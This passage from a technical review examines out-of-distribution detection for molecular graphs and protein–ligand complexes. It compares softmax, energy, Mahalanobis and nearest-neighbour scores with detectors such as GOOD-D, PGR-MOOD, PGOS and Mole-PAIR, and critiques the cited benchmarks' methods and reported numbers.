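He and colleagues tested six standard scores on five datasets. EC50 and IC50 come from DrugOOD, and HIV, PCBA and ZINC come from GOOD. EC50 is the concentration at which a compound produces half its maximum effect. PCBA combines 128 yes-or-no assays. ZINC records a measure of solubility, which He and colleagues split at the median into two classes.

The two encoders were MiniMol, which takes a 2D molecular graph as input, and Uni-Mol, a transformer that takes the 3D coordinates of the atoms. Both stayed frozen and produced a 512-number embedding for each molecule. A three-layer classifier with 64 hidden units learned to predict the labels from these embeddings. Softmax confidence, ODIN and energy used the classifier's logits. The three distance scores used its last hidden layer, so they depended on the classifier's training as well as the encoder. The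 DrugOOD tests had 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD molecules, and the GOOD tests had 2,000 of each.

Each cell of the table gives the AUROC with MiniMol, then with Uni-Mol.

| Split | Softmax | ODIN | Energy | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | Local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size, EC50 | 0.449 / 0.722 | 0.450 / 0.656 | 0.527 / 0.652 | 0.831 / 0.784 | 0.855 / 0.747 | 0.838 / 0.855 |
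| Size, IC50 | 0.515 / 0.637 | 0.516 / 0.591 | 0.573 / 0.598 | 0.751 / 0.723 | 0.765 / 0.660 | 0.745 / 0.759 |
| Size, HIV | 0.194 / 0.218 | 0.336 / 0.278 | 0.167 / 0.243 | 0.918 / 0.826 | 0.921 / 0.826 | 0.889 / 0.860 |
| Size, PCBA | 0.697 / 0.350 | 0.691 / 0.353 | 0.735 / 0.350 | 0.728 / 0.690 | 0.527 / 0.668 | 0.687 / 0.607 |
| Size, ZINC | 0.398 / 0.369 | 0.398 / 0.369 | 0.398 / 0.369 | 0.593 / 0.643 | 0.676 / 0.686 | 0.688 / 0.621 |
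| Scaffold, EC50 | 0.677 / 0.694 | 0.633 / 0.621 | 0.685 / 0.691 | 0.660 / 0.724 | 0.671 / 0.704 | 0.665 / 0.748 |
| Scaffold, IC50 | 0.574 / 0.585 | 0.575 / 0.546 | 0.562 / 0.542 | 0.620 / 0.699 | 0.655 / 0.682 | 0.625 / 0.717 |
| Scaffold, HIV | 0.408 / 0.465 | 0.390 / 0.451 | 0.388 / 0.476 | 0.503 / 0.567 | 0.562 / 0.580 | 0.508 / 0.594 |
| Scaffold, PCBA | 0.632 / 0.476 | 0.623 / 0.445 | 0.642 / 0.476 | 0.564 / 0.568 | 0.459 / 0.553 | 0.564 / 0.538 |
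| Scaffold, ZINC | 0.359 / 0.352 | 0.360 / 0.352 | 0.359 / 0.352 | 0.638 / 0.643 | 0.636 / 0.645 | 0.544 / 0.577 |
| Assay, EC50 | 0.420 / 0.547 | 0.437 / 0.558 | 0.455 / 0.547 | 0.572 / 0.591 | 0.569 / 0.599 | 0.537 / 0.558 |
| Assay, IC50 | 0.600 / 0.549 | 0.614 / 0.538 | 0.569 / 0.551 | 0.516 / 0.562 | 0.502 / 0.575 | 0.564 / 0.547 |

Mahalanobis distance beat softmax confidence in 21 of the 24 combinations of split and encoder. Its AUROC averaged 0.75 on the size splits, compared with 0.45 for softmax confidence. The averages were 0.62 and 0.52 on the scaffold splits, and 0.56 and 0.53 on the assay splits. Softmax confidence fell below 0.5 in half of the combinations, while Mahalanobis distance never did.

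On the EC50 scaffold split with MiniMol, energy had a higher AUROC than Mahalanobis distance (0.685 versus 0.660). This is weak evidence that energy is the better score, because Mahalanobis distance had a higher area under the precision–recall curve (0.696 versus 0.625) and also a higher AUROC with Uni-Mol.

With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID molecules, most of these detectors would be of little use. The best result was on the HIV size split with MiniMol, where nearest neighbours still accepted 28% of the OOD molecules. Softmax confidence accepted 98% in the same setting. On the scaffold splits, every distance score accepted at least 81% of OOD molecules, and on the assay splits all six scores accepted at least 90%.

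### Confident answers about small molecules

The most extreme reversals are on the HIV size split. He and colleagues don't isolate the cause, but class imbalance is a plausible one. *Graph Networks with Spectral Message Passing* (2021) reports that the HIV dataset has 41,127 molecules with an average of 25.5 atoms, and that only a few per cent are active. A classifier trained on such data will predict "inactive" unless it detects structures typical of active compounds. A molecule of ten atoms has little room for these structures, so the classifier can predict "inactive" with very high confidence.

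A classifier's higher confidence on out-of-distribution (OOD) molecules may be correct. Suppose the in-distribution molecules are large and one in 30 is active, while the OOD molecules are small and only one in 200 is active. A well-calibrated classifier based only on these rates would predict "inactive" with a confidence of 0.967 for every large molecule and 0.995 for every small one. Scored by confidence, every small molecule would rank as more in-distribution than every large one. The AUROC would be zero, even though the classifier's confidence was correct in both groups. A reversed ranking therefore means that the OOD score has failed, but not necessarily that the classifier has.

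Pooling probably isn't the main cause of the reversal. Sum pooling tends to give small graphs lower confidence, which would have helped on this split. The reversal also appears with both encoders, even though one takes a 2D graph and the other takes 3D coordinates, so the data and labels they share are the more likely cause.

The IC50 data give some support to the class-imbalance explanation. In the core version, 88% of the molecules count as active. Small molecules tend to bind more weakly, so the classifier should lean less towards its usual answer, "active", and be less confident. Softmax confidence isn't reversed on this size split, where its AUROCs are 0.515 and 0.637.

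PCBA fits this explanation less well. Only 1.4% of its labels are positive, as Gui and colleagues note, so models should again confidently predict that small molecules are inactive. The ranking is reversed with Uni-Mol (0.350) but not with MiniMol (0.697), so class imbalance can't be the whole explanation. Plotting the predicted probability of activity against the number of atoms would be a simple way to test how much of the reversal class imbalance accounts for.

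### Why a reversed score can't simply be flipped

Changing the sign of a score turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A. On the HIV size split with MiniMol, this would raise the AUROC of softmax confidence from 0.194 to 0.806, but on the PCBA size split with the same encoder, the AUROC would fall from 0.697 to 0.303.

Knowing that the unfamiliar molecules will be small isn't enough to decide which score to use. On EC50, softmax confidence ranks small molecules correctly with Uni-Mol (0.722) but in reverse with MiniMol (0.449). On PCBA, it ranks them correctly with MiniMol and in reverse with Uni-Mol. The user would need to score examples of the unfamiliar molecules with the same encoder and classifier they plan to use. Even then, the next batch could be unfamiliar in some other way.

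In practice, unfamiliar molecules may also come from a mix of shifts. If half come from a shift with an AUROC of 0.2 and half from one with an AUROC of 0.7, the overall AUROC against the same ID molecules is the average, 0.45. Flipping the score raises it only to 0.55.

Another option is to flag scores that are unusually high or unusually low, which can work if unfamiliar molecules score outside the range of familiar ones. With softmax confidence, a good classifier already gives many familiar molecules a score close to the maximum of 1, so unfamiliar molecules can hardly score higher. Energy has no such upper limit and may suit a two-sided test better, though the results above don't cover this.

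Counting atoms is a much simpler way to detect a shift in size. In the HIV size split, every training molecule has between 17 and 222 atoms and every OOD molecule falls outside that range, so a detector that flags molecules outside the range separates the two sets perfectly. The best of the six scores reached 0.921. The atom-count detector also doesn't require the user to know in advance whether unfamiliar molecules will be too small or too large.

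### Distances that respond to size

Distance scores don't depend on which class a molecule resembles, so class imbalance affects them less directly. Their success on size splits agrees with the earlier pooling calculations, where small graphs tended to lie further from the class mean under both mean and sum pooling.

This explanation is also an inference. He and colleagues measured distances in the classifier's hidden layer, after several nonlinear steps, and Uni-Mol doesn't use message passing. However, Mole-PAIR, a detector that He and colleagues trained with OOD examples from the same kind of shift, reached at least 0.999 on every size split, so both encoders' embeddings do retain information about size.

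In DrugOOD and the HIV data, the OOD molecules are always smaller than the training molecules, so an AUROC of 0.918 doesn't show that Mahalanobis distance would catch molecules that are too large. The mean-pooling calculation predicts that large unfamiliar molecules have smaller distances than the training molecules, so a chemist who gives a long peptide to a network trained on ordinary drugs might get no warning. Swapping the training and test sides of the size split would show whether the distance scores respond to any unusual size or only to small ones.

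### New scaffolds from familiar fragments

A small change to a molecular graph can produce a new scaffold. Diphenylmethane has two benzene rings joined by one carbon atom, and bibenzyl has the same rings joined by two. Their Bemis–Murcko scaffolds differ, so bibenzyl would be OOD if the training set contained only diphenylmethane's scaffold.

If each atom's starting features depend only on its own element, hydrogens and aromaticity, message passing finds little difference between them at first.

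| Rounds of message passing | Bibenzyl atoms whose vectors also occur in diphenylmethane |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14 of 14 |
| 1 | 12 of 14 |
| 2 | 10 of 14 |
| 3 | 6 of 14 |

The difference begins at the linking carbons and spreads outwards by one bond per round of message passing. Pooling then combines the changed atoms with the unchanged ones, so the new scaffold may change the molecule's embedding only slightly. Other scaffolds are far less like those in the training set, but both kinds count equally as new under the definition.

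This probably explains part of the weak results on scaffold splits. On HIV, Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.503 with MiniMol and 0.567 with Uni-Mol. The classifier may remove more of the signal, since the benchmark's designers chose scaffolds as a feature that shouldn't determine the label. Mole-PAIR works directly on the 512-number embeddings, and its AUROC of 0.777 with MiniMol shows that they retain some information about the shift. Computing Mahalanobis distance on those embeddings would show how much the classifier's hidden layer loses.

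Both encoders were pretrained on large chemical datasets before He and colleagues froze them. A scaffold that is absent from the classifier's training set may have been common in the encoder's, in which case its embedding need not be unusual.

New scaffolds can affect softmax confidence in a similar way to small size. If a classifier recognises active HIV compounds partly by the core structures of known drug series, it will confidently predict that a molecule without any of those cores is inactive. This would be consistent with the reversed AUROCs of 0.408 and 0.465, but no experiment here separates this cause from others.

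Under assay shift, none of the six scores exceeded an AUROC of 0.614, which is unsurprising because the assay can change while the molecules stay the same. Training a detector on OOD examples helped only a little, with AUROCs of 0.640 to 0.711, so the embeddings seem to contain little information about the shift.

### Does the model get the flagged molecules wrong?

A chemist usually wants to know whether to trust a prediction, and whether the molecule comes from the training population matters only as evidence about that. Ji and colleagues report their predictor's accuracy on both sides of each split, so we can estimate how strong this evidence is. The last column gives the result of the earlier formula for a perfect error detector.

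| Split (core IC50) | Errors on ID molecules | Errors on OOD molecules | OOD AUROC of a perfect error detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 6.3% | 28.5% | 0.61 |
| Scaffold | 9.5% | 23.7% | 0.57 |
| Assay | 10.7% | 17.9% | 0.54 |

Suppose a perfect OOD detector screens 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD molecules from the size split. It flags 285 wrong predictions and 715 correct ones, and accepts about 63 wrong ones. A flagged prediction is four to five times as likely to be wrong as an accepted one, so the flags help decide which predictions to check first. But discarding every flagged prediction would mostly discard correct ones.

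Even perfect detection would help less on the assay split. A flagged prediction would be only 1.7 times as likely to be wrong, and more than a third of the errors would still be on accepted molecules.

On the IC50 size split, Mahalanobis distance had OOD AUROCs of 0.751 and 0.723, well above the 0.61 that a perfect error detector would get. To reach those values, it must rank many small molecules as unfamiliar even though the predictor gets them right. The comparison is rough because Ji and colleagues trained a different network, and He and colleagues describe using a larger and noisier version of the data, but it does show that a score with a higher OOD AUROC isn't necessarily better at finding errors.

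Counting errors also treats every error as equally harmful. A classifier that called every HIV molecule inactive would be right about 97% of the time but miss every potential drug. On the HIV size split, Gui and colleagues found that the predictor's AUC fell from 83.72 to 59.94, so it was poor at picking out the active small molecules. If softmax confidence is highest for small molecules, a chemist who trusts the confident answers will overlook the active ones.

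The materials benchmark discussed earlier linked distance scores to error by comparing whole shifts. This comparison doesn't establish that the most distant material within a dataset has the largest error.

### The applicability domain

Chemists worked on this problem before they had GNNs. They call the range of compounds for which a model's predictions are reliable its applicability domain, and they often judge it by similarity to the training compounds. This relies on the hypothesis that molecules with similar structures tend to have similar biological activity. Ji and colleagues also describe this hypothesis as the basis of ligand-based prediction.

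Tanimoto similarity, a standard measure, compares fingerprints, which list the small fragments each molecule contains. It is the number of fragments two molecules share divided by the number that occur in either. If a training molecule has 20 fragments, a new molecule has 25, and they share 15, their similarity is 15/30 = 0.5. One minus the new molecule's highest similarity to any training molecule serves as an OOD score.

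A nearest-neighbour score on molecular fingerprints uses a fixed definition of distance. No classifier shapes the fingerprint, so training can't make the score ignore fragments that are irrelevant to the label. The drawback is that these fragments count as much as ones that determine whether the molecule binds. Fingerprints also record mostly local fragments, so a molecule that combines familiar fragments in a new arrangement can still score as close to the training data.

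Similarity to the training set fails as a guide to error at activity cliffs, where a small structural change sharply reduces a molecule's activity. A new molecule may be almost identical to a training compound, and well inside the applicability domain, but the prediction may still be badly wrong. The BACE inhibitors discussed earlier seem to be such a case, since they include close relatives with very different potencies. A prediction can also be safe for a molecule unlike anything in the training set, such as a tiny molecule that is obviously inactive.

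The six scores in He et al. don't include fingerprint similarity. It requires no training and little computation, so it would be a good baseline for judging whether distances between learned embeddings improve detection.

### Protein–ligand complexes in three dimensions

A 2D graph records which atoms share a bond, but not where the molecule sits in a protein's binding pocket, so a drug has the same graph whether it is in the correct position or turned the wrong way round. Uni-Mol's coordinates don't solve this, since they describe the molecule without the protein.

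*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (Graber, Armegioiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for the whole complex, which consists of the protein pocket and the bound molecule, or ligand. The detector uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic examples.

1. Each atom or protein residue has 3D coordinates and a type. The model represents each type as a point on a sphere, so coordinates and types together form one continuous vector.
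2. During training, the method adds noise to this vector, and a graph neural network learns to recover the clean coordinates and types. If someone rotates the input complex, the predicted coordinates rotate with it.
3. The trained model defines a deterministic path between any complex and pure noise. The detector follows this path for each new complex.
4. It computes the log-likelihood of the complex from the path, along with 18 measurements of the path's geometry, such as how direct it is.

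If the velocity along the path is $v(x_t, t)$, the log-likelihood is

$$\ln p_0(x_0) = \ln p_T(x_T) + \int_0^T \nabla \cdot v(x_t, t)\,dt$$

Here $x_0$ is the complex and $x_T$ is the noise at the end of its path. The divergence $\nabla \cdot v$ measures how quickly nearby paths spread apart. If they spread a lot on the way to noise, they started close together, so the region around $x_0$ is dense with training data. The OOD score is the negative log-likelihood.

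Graber and colleagues compared 19,443 complexes from PDBbind, the database used in the experiments. They kept seven protein families out of training, including estrogen receptors, HIV proteases and a group of kinases. They also tested on a validation set from the training distribution and on CASF2016, an established benchmark that they made moderately unfamiliar by removing similar complexes from training.

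In eight of the nine test sets, the log-likelihoods agreed with separate measures of similarity. They were close to the training values for the validation set, intermediate for CASF2016, and lower for most of the withheld protein families. HIV proteases showed the largest shift. But the test distributions overlapped considerably with the training distribution, possibly because the split withheld proteins but not ligands, so an unfamiliar pocket could contain a familiar kind of molecule.

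The log-likelihood failed on the remaining set, a protein family with simple interactions, by scoring it as in-distribution. Generative models often give simple inputs high likelihoods. Suppose the parts of a complex are independent. A complex with ten typical parts, each with probability 0.5, has a total probability of about 0.001. One with three unusual parts, each with probability 0.2, has a total probability of 0.008, so it looks more familiar. A simple input can look familiar because it contains so little, as with softmax confidence on small HIV molecules.

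Adding the 18 path measurements corrected this failure and separated ID from OOD complexes more consistently. A familiar complex should follow a fairly direct path, because the training data determine the flow well in that region. Where there is little data, the flow is poorly determined and the path becomes erratic. A short but erratic path can therefore help identify a simple complex as OOD when the likelihood does not.

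The similarity measures extend the applicability domain to three dimensions. For each pair of complexes, Graber and colleagues added the Tanimoto similarity of the ligands, the structural similarity of the proteins and a term for how closely the ligands' positions match, giving a total between 0 and 3. They then found the closest test complex for each of 10,510 training complexes. For a detector, it is more relevant to find the closest training complex for each test complex. A test set of one complex would look very unfamiliar by their measure even if the training set contained an exact copy, because almost all the other training complexes would have no close match. The withheld families are probably unfamiliar anyway, since they were removed by protein family, but the measure exaggerates the contrast between a narrow family and a diverse validation set.

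The log-likelihoods also correlated with the errors of GEMS, a separate model that predicts how strongly a ligand binds. The diffusion model learned from the same complexes as GEMS but without binding strengths, so its score can help identify unreliable predictions from a model it has no access to. This would be most useful within a single protein family, where a chemist has to choose between candidate ligands. But a correlation across families could arise simply because GEMS does worse on some proteins than on others.

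## Detectors designed for whole graphs

The standard scores use embeddings or logits from a network trained for another task, usually predicting a property. Researchers have also built detectors specifically to recognise OOD graphs. GOOD-D learns only from in-distribution graphs, PGR-MOOD and PGOS generate artificial outliers, and Mole-PAIR trains on real OOD molecules. Their results aren't directly comparable, because detection is much easier when a method can train on OOD examples.

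### Comparing two views of a graph

*GOOD-D* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2023) introduced a detector that needs no class labels. It learns how node features and graph structure go together in the training graphs, then flags graphs where the two match poorly.

1. GOOD-D makes two versions, or views, of each graph. The feature view is the original graph. The structure view keeps the edges but replaces each node's features with its number of neighbours and the probabilities that a random walk from the node is back there after one, two, three or more steps.
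2. A separate GNN encodes each view, and sum pooling gives one embedding per view.
3. Training makes the two embeddings of the same graph similar and those of different graphs dissimilar. It does the same for the nodes within each graph. It also clusters the training graphs and pulls each one towards the centre of its cluster.
4. For a new graph, GOOD-D computes the errors at these three levels, standardises each using its mean and spread on the training graphs, and adds them up to get the OOD score.

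In ethanol, for example, a two-step random walk from an end atom returns to it half the time, while one from the middle atom always returns. These return probabilities also distinguish decalin from bicyclopentyl, which ordinary message passing can't do.

Many contrastive methods create the second view of a graph by randomly deleting edges or changing features. Liu, Ding and colleagues avoid this because a small change can turn a familiar molecule into an unfamiliar one. Training would then teach the encoder to give both molecules similar embeddings.

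For whole graphs, the error is

$$\ell = -\ln \frac{e^{s(z,z')/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s(z,z'_j)/\tau}}$$

where z and z′ are the embeddings of the graph's two views, s is cosine similarity, τ is a temperature, and the sum runs over the other graphs in the batch. Take τ = 0.2 and a batch with three other graphs. If a familiar graph's views have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the other graphs, the error is −2.90. For an unfamiliar graph whose views have a similarity of only 0.3, it is 0.10.

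A graph's score can depend on its batch because the formula includes the other graphs. If the three other graphs closely resembled the familiar graph, with a similarity of 0.8, the familiar graph's error would rise to 0.60, higher than the unfamiliar graph's.

Symmetry causes a similar problem at the node level. The six carbons of benzene are identical in both views, so the encoder can't match each carbon to itself any better than to any of the other five. The error is ln 5, or about 1.61, no matter how many benzene molecules the training set contains.

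Liu, Ding and colleagues tested GOOD-D on ten pairs of datasets, treating one dataset in each pair as ID and the other as OOD. GOOD-D's AUROC averaged 0.81, compared with 0.71 for Mahalanobis distance on embeddings from GraphCL, a general contrastive method. The results ranged from 0.99 on one pair of molecular datasets to 0.62 on a pair of protein datasets.

### Prototype molecules instead of reconstructions

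A generative model should reconstruct molecules similar to its training data better than unfamiliar ones. *Optimizing OOD Detection in Molecular Graphs* first applies this idea in a simple detector called GR-MOOD. A diffusion model adds noise to the input molecule and then removes it step by step. A GNN embeds the original and the reconstruction, and the detector flags the molecule as OOD if the two embeddings have low similarity.

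GR-MOOD is slow because it repeats the whole reconstruction process for every molecule. Diffusion models can need hundreds or thousands of steps, and good reconstructions took many steps in the experiments. At 1,000 steps per molecule, screening a million molecules would take a billion passes through the network.

It also separated familiar and unfamiliar molecules poorly. It reconstructed each molecule from a noisy copy, so the result tended to resemble the original even when the molecule was unfamiliar. Many molecules also share parts such as benzene rings, so their embeddings were similar.

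The improved version, PGR-MOOD, generates a set of reference molecules, or prototypes, in advance.

1. A copy of the diffusion model with altered weights generates distorted molecules, which stand in for OOD ones.
2. PGR-MOOD takes a batch of 128 training molecules, picks one at random and adds noise to it.
3. While the diffusion model removes the noise, an extra term steers the result towards the batch and away from the distorted molecules. The result is one prototype.
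4. Repeating this for every batch gives the full set, so 10,000 training molecules produce 79 prototypes.
5. A new molecule's OOD score is its distance to the nearest prototype.

The distance, called fused Gromov–Wasserstein, matches the atoms of one molecule to those of another and measures how badly the best match fits:

$$d = \min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j,k,l} \Big[\alpha\,(A_{ij}-A'_{kl})^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\lVert x_i-x'_k\rVert^2\Big]\,\pi_{ik}\,\pi_{jl}$$

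A is 1 for bonded pairs of atoms and 0 for other pairs, x contains an atom's features, and $\pi_{ik}$ is the weight matched between atom i of one molecule and atom k of the other. Each atom's total weight is 1 divided by the number of atoms in its molecule. Setting α = 0.5 balances bonds against features.

With the carbon and oxygen features used earlier, the distance between ethanol and dimethyl ether is 0.22. The best match pairs carbon with carbon and oxygen with oxygen, which leaves one bond in each molecule without a counterpart. Ethanol and propane have the same bonds but differ in one atom, and their distance is 0.33.

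Bonds contribute less to the distance in larger molecules. If two molecules each have 30 atoms and 32 bonds, only about 7% of each molecule's atom pairs are bonded, so the bond term can't exceed 0.07. Changing the elements of two atoms adds about as much. With these features, the distance would therefore change little for a new scaffold made of the same elements.

The experiments covered ten splits from DrugOOD and GOOD, and the table gives the average AUROC for each kind of shift.

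| Shift | Softmax confidence | GOOD-D | GR-MOOD | PGR-MOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size (4 splits) | 0.563 | 0.836 | 0.709 | 0.909 |
| Scaffold (4 splits) | 0.562 | 0.790 | 0.703 | 0.878 |
| Assay (2 splits) | 0.532 | 0.733 | 0.610 | 0.852 |

PGR-MOOD had the highest AUROC on all ten splits on which it was compared with GOOD-D. It led by more than 0.01 on nine of them and by 0.009 on the tenth, PCBA scaffold. It also used less memory and trained faster than GOOD-D, but took slightly longer to score graphs.

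PGR-MOOD seems to improve on GR-MOOD mainly by comparing inputs with fixed prototypes. Replacing its new distance with the old embedding similarity lowered AUROC by at most 0.021, and removing the distorted molecules lowered it by at most 0.026, while the average gap between the two detectors is 0.20. With embedding similarity, PGR-MOOD is close to a nearest-neighbour score that uses generated molecules as the neighbours. Using a similar number of real training molecules instead would show whether the diffusion model is needed.

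### Generating outliers between clusters

*Learning to Explore* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced PGOS, which generates artificial OOD graphs and uses them to train GOOD-D. PGOS looks for outliers in the gaps between clusters of familiar graphs.

1. An autoencoder learns to turn graphs into embeddings and to rebuild them from those embeddings. Extra training losses group the embeddings into clusters and push the clusters apart.
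2. A reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns from rewards which moves to make, starts halfway between two cluster centres and moves through the embedding space. It incurs a penalty for entering or approaching a cluster, and it can't leave a sphere that encloses the training data.
3. The autoencoder turns points along the agent's path into graphs, until there are as many outliers as training graphs.
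4. GOOD-D trains on the familiar graphs as before, with an additional loss for the outliers.

For a cluster with radius r and safety margin δ, the reward at distance d from its centre is

$$R = -\Big(1-\frac{d-r}{\delta}\Big)^2 \quad \text{if } d < r+\delta, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

With a radius of 2 and a margin of 1, the reward is −4 at distance 1, −1 at the cluster's edge, −0.25 at distance 2.5 and 0 from distance 3 onwards.

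This reward is a fixed distance rule, although Sun and colleagues criticise earlier methods for choosing outliers by fixed rules about distance or density. It doesn't measure whether an outlier improves the detector, and all points beyond the margins receive the same reward. A separate term encourages more varied moves near the edges of clusters. Comparing PGOS with a simpler method that draws random points inside the sphere and discards those too close to a cluster would show what the learned agent adds.

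PGOS had an average AUROC of 0.83 on the same ten dataset pairs as GOOD-D, which averaged 0.81. The gain is probably about 0.03, and PGOS did better on seven of the ten pairs. Sun and colleagues list GOOD-D's average as 0.72, but this looks like a copying error. The ten AUROCs and standard deviations in their GOOD-D row match, to rounding, those that Liu, Ding and colleagues reported for a different method, GLocalKD.

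The correction also changes how to interpret the test without the agent. On BZR and COX2, two sets of drug-like molecules, removing the agent lowered PGOS's AUROC from 0.948 to about 0.78. GOOD-D had reached 0.950 on the same pair without any outliers. Badly placed outliers may therefore do harm, for example by teaching the detector to flag graphs that resemble familiar ones. A weaker implementation of GOOD-D inside PGOS could also explain the difference.

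### Training on pairs of real molecules

Mole-PAIR, the detector that He and colleagues developed, uses real OOD molecules. It keeps MiniMol or Uni-Mol frozen and trains a small network to turn the 512-number embedding into an OOD score. Training uses pairs of one ID and one OOD molecule, with the loss

$$L = \ln\!\big(1 + e^{-\beta\,(S_{\text{OOD}} - S_{\text{ID}})}\big)$$

where β = 0.1 controls how sharply the loss responds to the gap between the scores.

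The loss targets AUROC because AUROC is the share of such pairs in which the OOD molecule scores higher. Training can't maximise this share directly by gradient descent, because a tiny change in the scores usually leaves every pair in the same order, so the gradient is zero. The pairwise loss replaces the count of misranked pairs with a smooth penalty:

| OOD score minus ID score | Order | Loss | Strength of the correction |
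|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | Wrong | 1.31 | 0.073 |
| 0 | Tied | 0.69 | 0.050 |
| 10 | Right | 0.31 | 0.027 |

The last column is the size of the loss's derivative with respect to the gap. It is largest for misranked pairs, so they get the strongest correction. Adding a constant to every score changes neither the loss nor AUROC, so He et al. add a small penalty that keeps the scores near zero.

He and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, minimising this pairwise loss gives the best possible AUROC. In this ideal case, the score is proportional to the log-odds that a molecule is OOD. An ordinary classifier trained to label single molecules as ID or OOD would learn the same ranking, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer pairs. A pairwise loss could still work better with limited data. They show that a pairwise loss separated the scores better than two per-molecule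 losses on the IC50 scaffold split, but their main results don't compare the two kinds of loss.

The table compares Mole-PAIR with the best of the six standard scores on each split, using MiniMol.

| Split | Best standard score | Mole-PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| HIV size | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| IC50 scaffold | 0.655 | 0.983 |
| PCBA scaffold | 0.642 | 0.924 |
| HIV scaffold | 0.562 | 0.777 |
| EC50 assay | 0.572 | 0.711 |
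| IC50 assay | 0.614 | 0.660 |
| ZINC scaffold | 0.638 | 0.614 |

Mole-PAIR performed worse than Mahalanobis distance on the ZINC scaffold split, and the gap was wider with Uni-Mol (0.549 against 0.643). Its gains under assay shift have limited practical value. He and colleagues write that Mole-PAIR cut FPR95 on the assay splits to below 0.20, but their table lists values of 0.82 to 0.89.

The comparison is unequal because Mole-PAIR trained on OOD examples and the standard scores had none. Mole-PAIR used 2,000 ID and 2,000 OOD training molecules per DrugOOD split, and 5,000 of each per GOOD split. These OOD molecules came from the same kind of shift as the test molecules, so a detector tested on small molecules had trained on small molecules. He and colleagues don't specify whether the OOD training and test sets share scaffolds or assays. If they do, the detector could partly memorise them.

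The results therefore show how much OOD examples help, but they don't isolate the effect of the pairwise loss. An ordinary classifier trained on the same molecules would be a fairer comparison. The results also don't show how Mole-PAIR handles a shift it wasn't trained for. For example, a version trained on small OOD molecules might accept a large molecule with a new scaffold.

Mole-PAIR probably relies on more than new scaffolds to reach 0.983 on the IC50 scaffold split. A perfect yes-or-no detector of new scaffolds would reach at most about 0.72 on the core version of that dataset, though He and colleagues used a larger version, which may differ. Mole-PAIR may also be detecting the smaller size of the OOD molecules.

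The assay results are also hard to reconcile with those of PGR-MOOD, which reached 0.837 on IC50 and 0.867 on EC50 without real OOD examples. The frozen embeddings may lose information that a direct comparison of molecules keeps, or the two studies may have sampled the data differently. Testing both detectors on the same molecules would help explain the discrepancy.

Mole-PAIR is most useful when a laboratory already has a sample of the molecules it wants to flag. Training the small network takes little compute and doesn't change the encoder's own predictions.

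### Eighteen detectors on 35 datasets

UB-GOLD, the benchmark that Wang and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025, compares 18 detectors that train only on in-distribution graphs. Its 35 datasets cover four scenarios.

| Scenario | Datasets | What counts as unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic anomaly | 4 | Molecules with unexpected biological activity |
| Class-based anomaly | 11 | Graphs from a withheld class |
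| Shift between datasets | 10 | Graphs from another dataset in the same field |
| Shift within a dataset | 10 | Molecules that differ in size, scaffold or assay |

The table gives AUROCs for six of the detectors. The last one feeds GraphCL embeddings to a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around the training data.

| Detector | Average, all datasets | HIV size | HIV scaffold | ZINC size | ZINC scaffold |
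|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGNET | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| OCGTL | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| CVTGAD | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| GOOD-D | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| GOODAT | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| GraphCL with one-class SVM | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

The three detectors with the highest averages, SIGNET, OCGTL and CVTGAD, were developed for anomaly detection, so research on that problem carries over to OOD detection. But no detector did well everywhere, and none of the 18 exceeded 0.60 on ZINC scaffolds.

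On the HIV size split, 12 of the 18 detectors had AUROCs below 0.5. These detectors don't learn to predict HIV activity, so class imbalance can't directly explain this result, though it could explain why classifiers were so confident about small HIV molecules. Small molecules may be easier for the detectors to represent or reconstruct, much as a generative model can give simple inputs a high likelihood.

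Wang and colleagues also varied how far the OOD graphs were from the training data. Near-OOD graphs, which differ only slightly from the training graphs, were harder to detect than far-OOD graphs. A high AUROC on far-OOD graphs is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch near-OOD ones.

Most detectors also got worse when the training set contained some OOD graphs. A detector that learns from unlabelled data treats everything in its training set as in-distribution. For example, if a few molecules from an unwanted source get into a company's training set, a nearest-neighbour detector will give similar molecules low OOD scores.

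### Settings chosen on the test data

UB-GOLD has no validation set. For each detector and dataset, Wang and colleagues tried up to 20 random combinations of settings within one day and kept the one that performed best on the test data. They describe the results as upper bounds, since a user without labelled OOD graphs couldn't choose settings this way.

Part of the advantage comes from choosing settings that suit the test, and the rest is luck. Suppose 20 settings all have a true AUROC of 0.70, and each measured value has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest measured value will be about 0.79 on average. In practice, luck adds less than this because all settings use the same test graphs, which makes their errors correlated.

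AUROC is noisier on small test sets. The pair BZR and COX2 has 41 in-distribution and 41 out-of-distribution test graphs, so an AUROC near 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.05. For the molecular-shift datasets, with 500 of each, the standard error is about 0.01. One of the anomaly datasets has ten anomalies, so moving one from the bottom of the ranking to the top changes the AUROC by 0.10.

Because the settings were chosen on the test data, these results are an upper limit on what a user should expect from the same search without OOD labels, though a longer search might find better settings. If a detector still falls below 0.5 on HIV size, poor tuning is unlikely to be the reason.

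### Pairs of different datasets

Ten of UB-GOLD's datasets, the same pairs as in the GOOD-D and PGOS experiments, combine ID graphs from one collection with OOD graphs from another. Two collections can differ in ways that have little to do with the unfamiliarity a user cares about. For example, one may contain mostly small molecules, or include hydrogen atoms that the other leaves out. A detector could then separate them almost perfectly by counting atoms, yet still fail on unfamiliar molecules prepared in the same way as the training data.

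Detection can also be hard because the paired datasets overlap. In one pair, the ID graphs come from ENZYMES and the OOD graphs from PROTEINS, which also contains enzymes. If a detector correctly recognises these as enzymes and labels them ID, that counts as an error. This may partly explain why GOOD-D reached only 0.62 on this pair.

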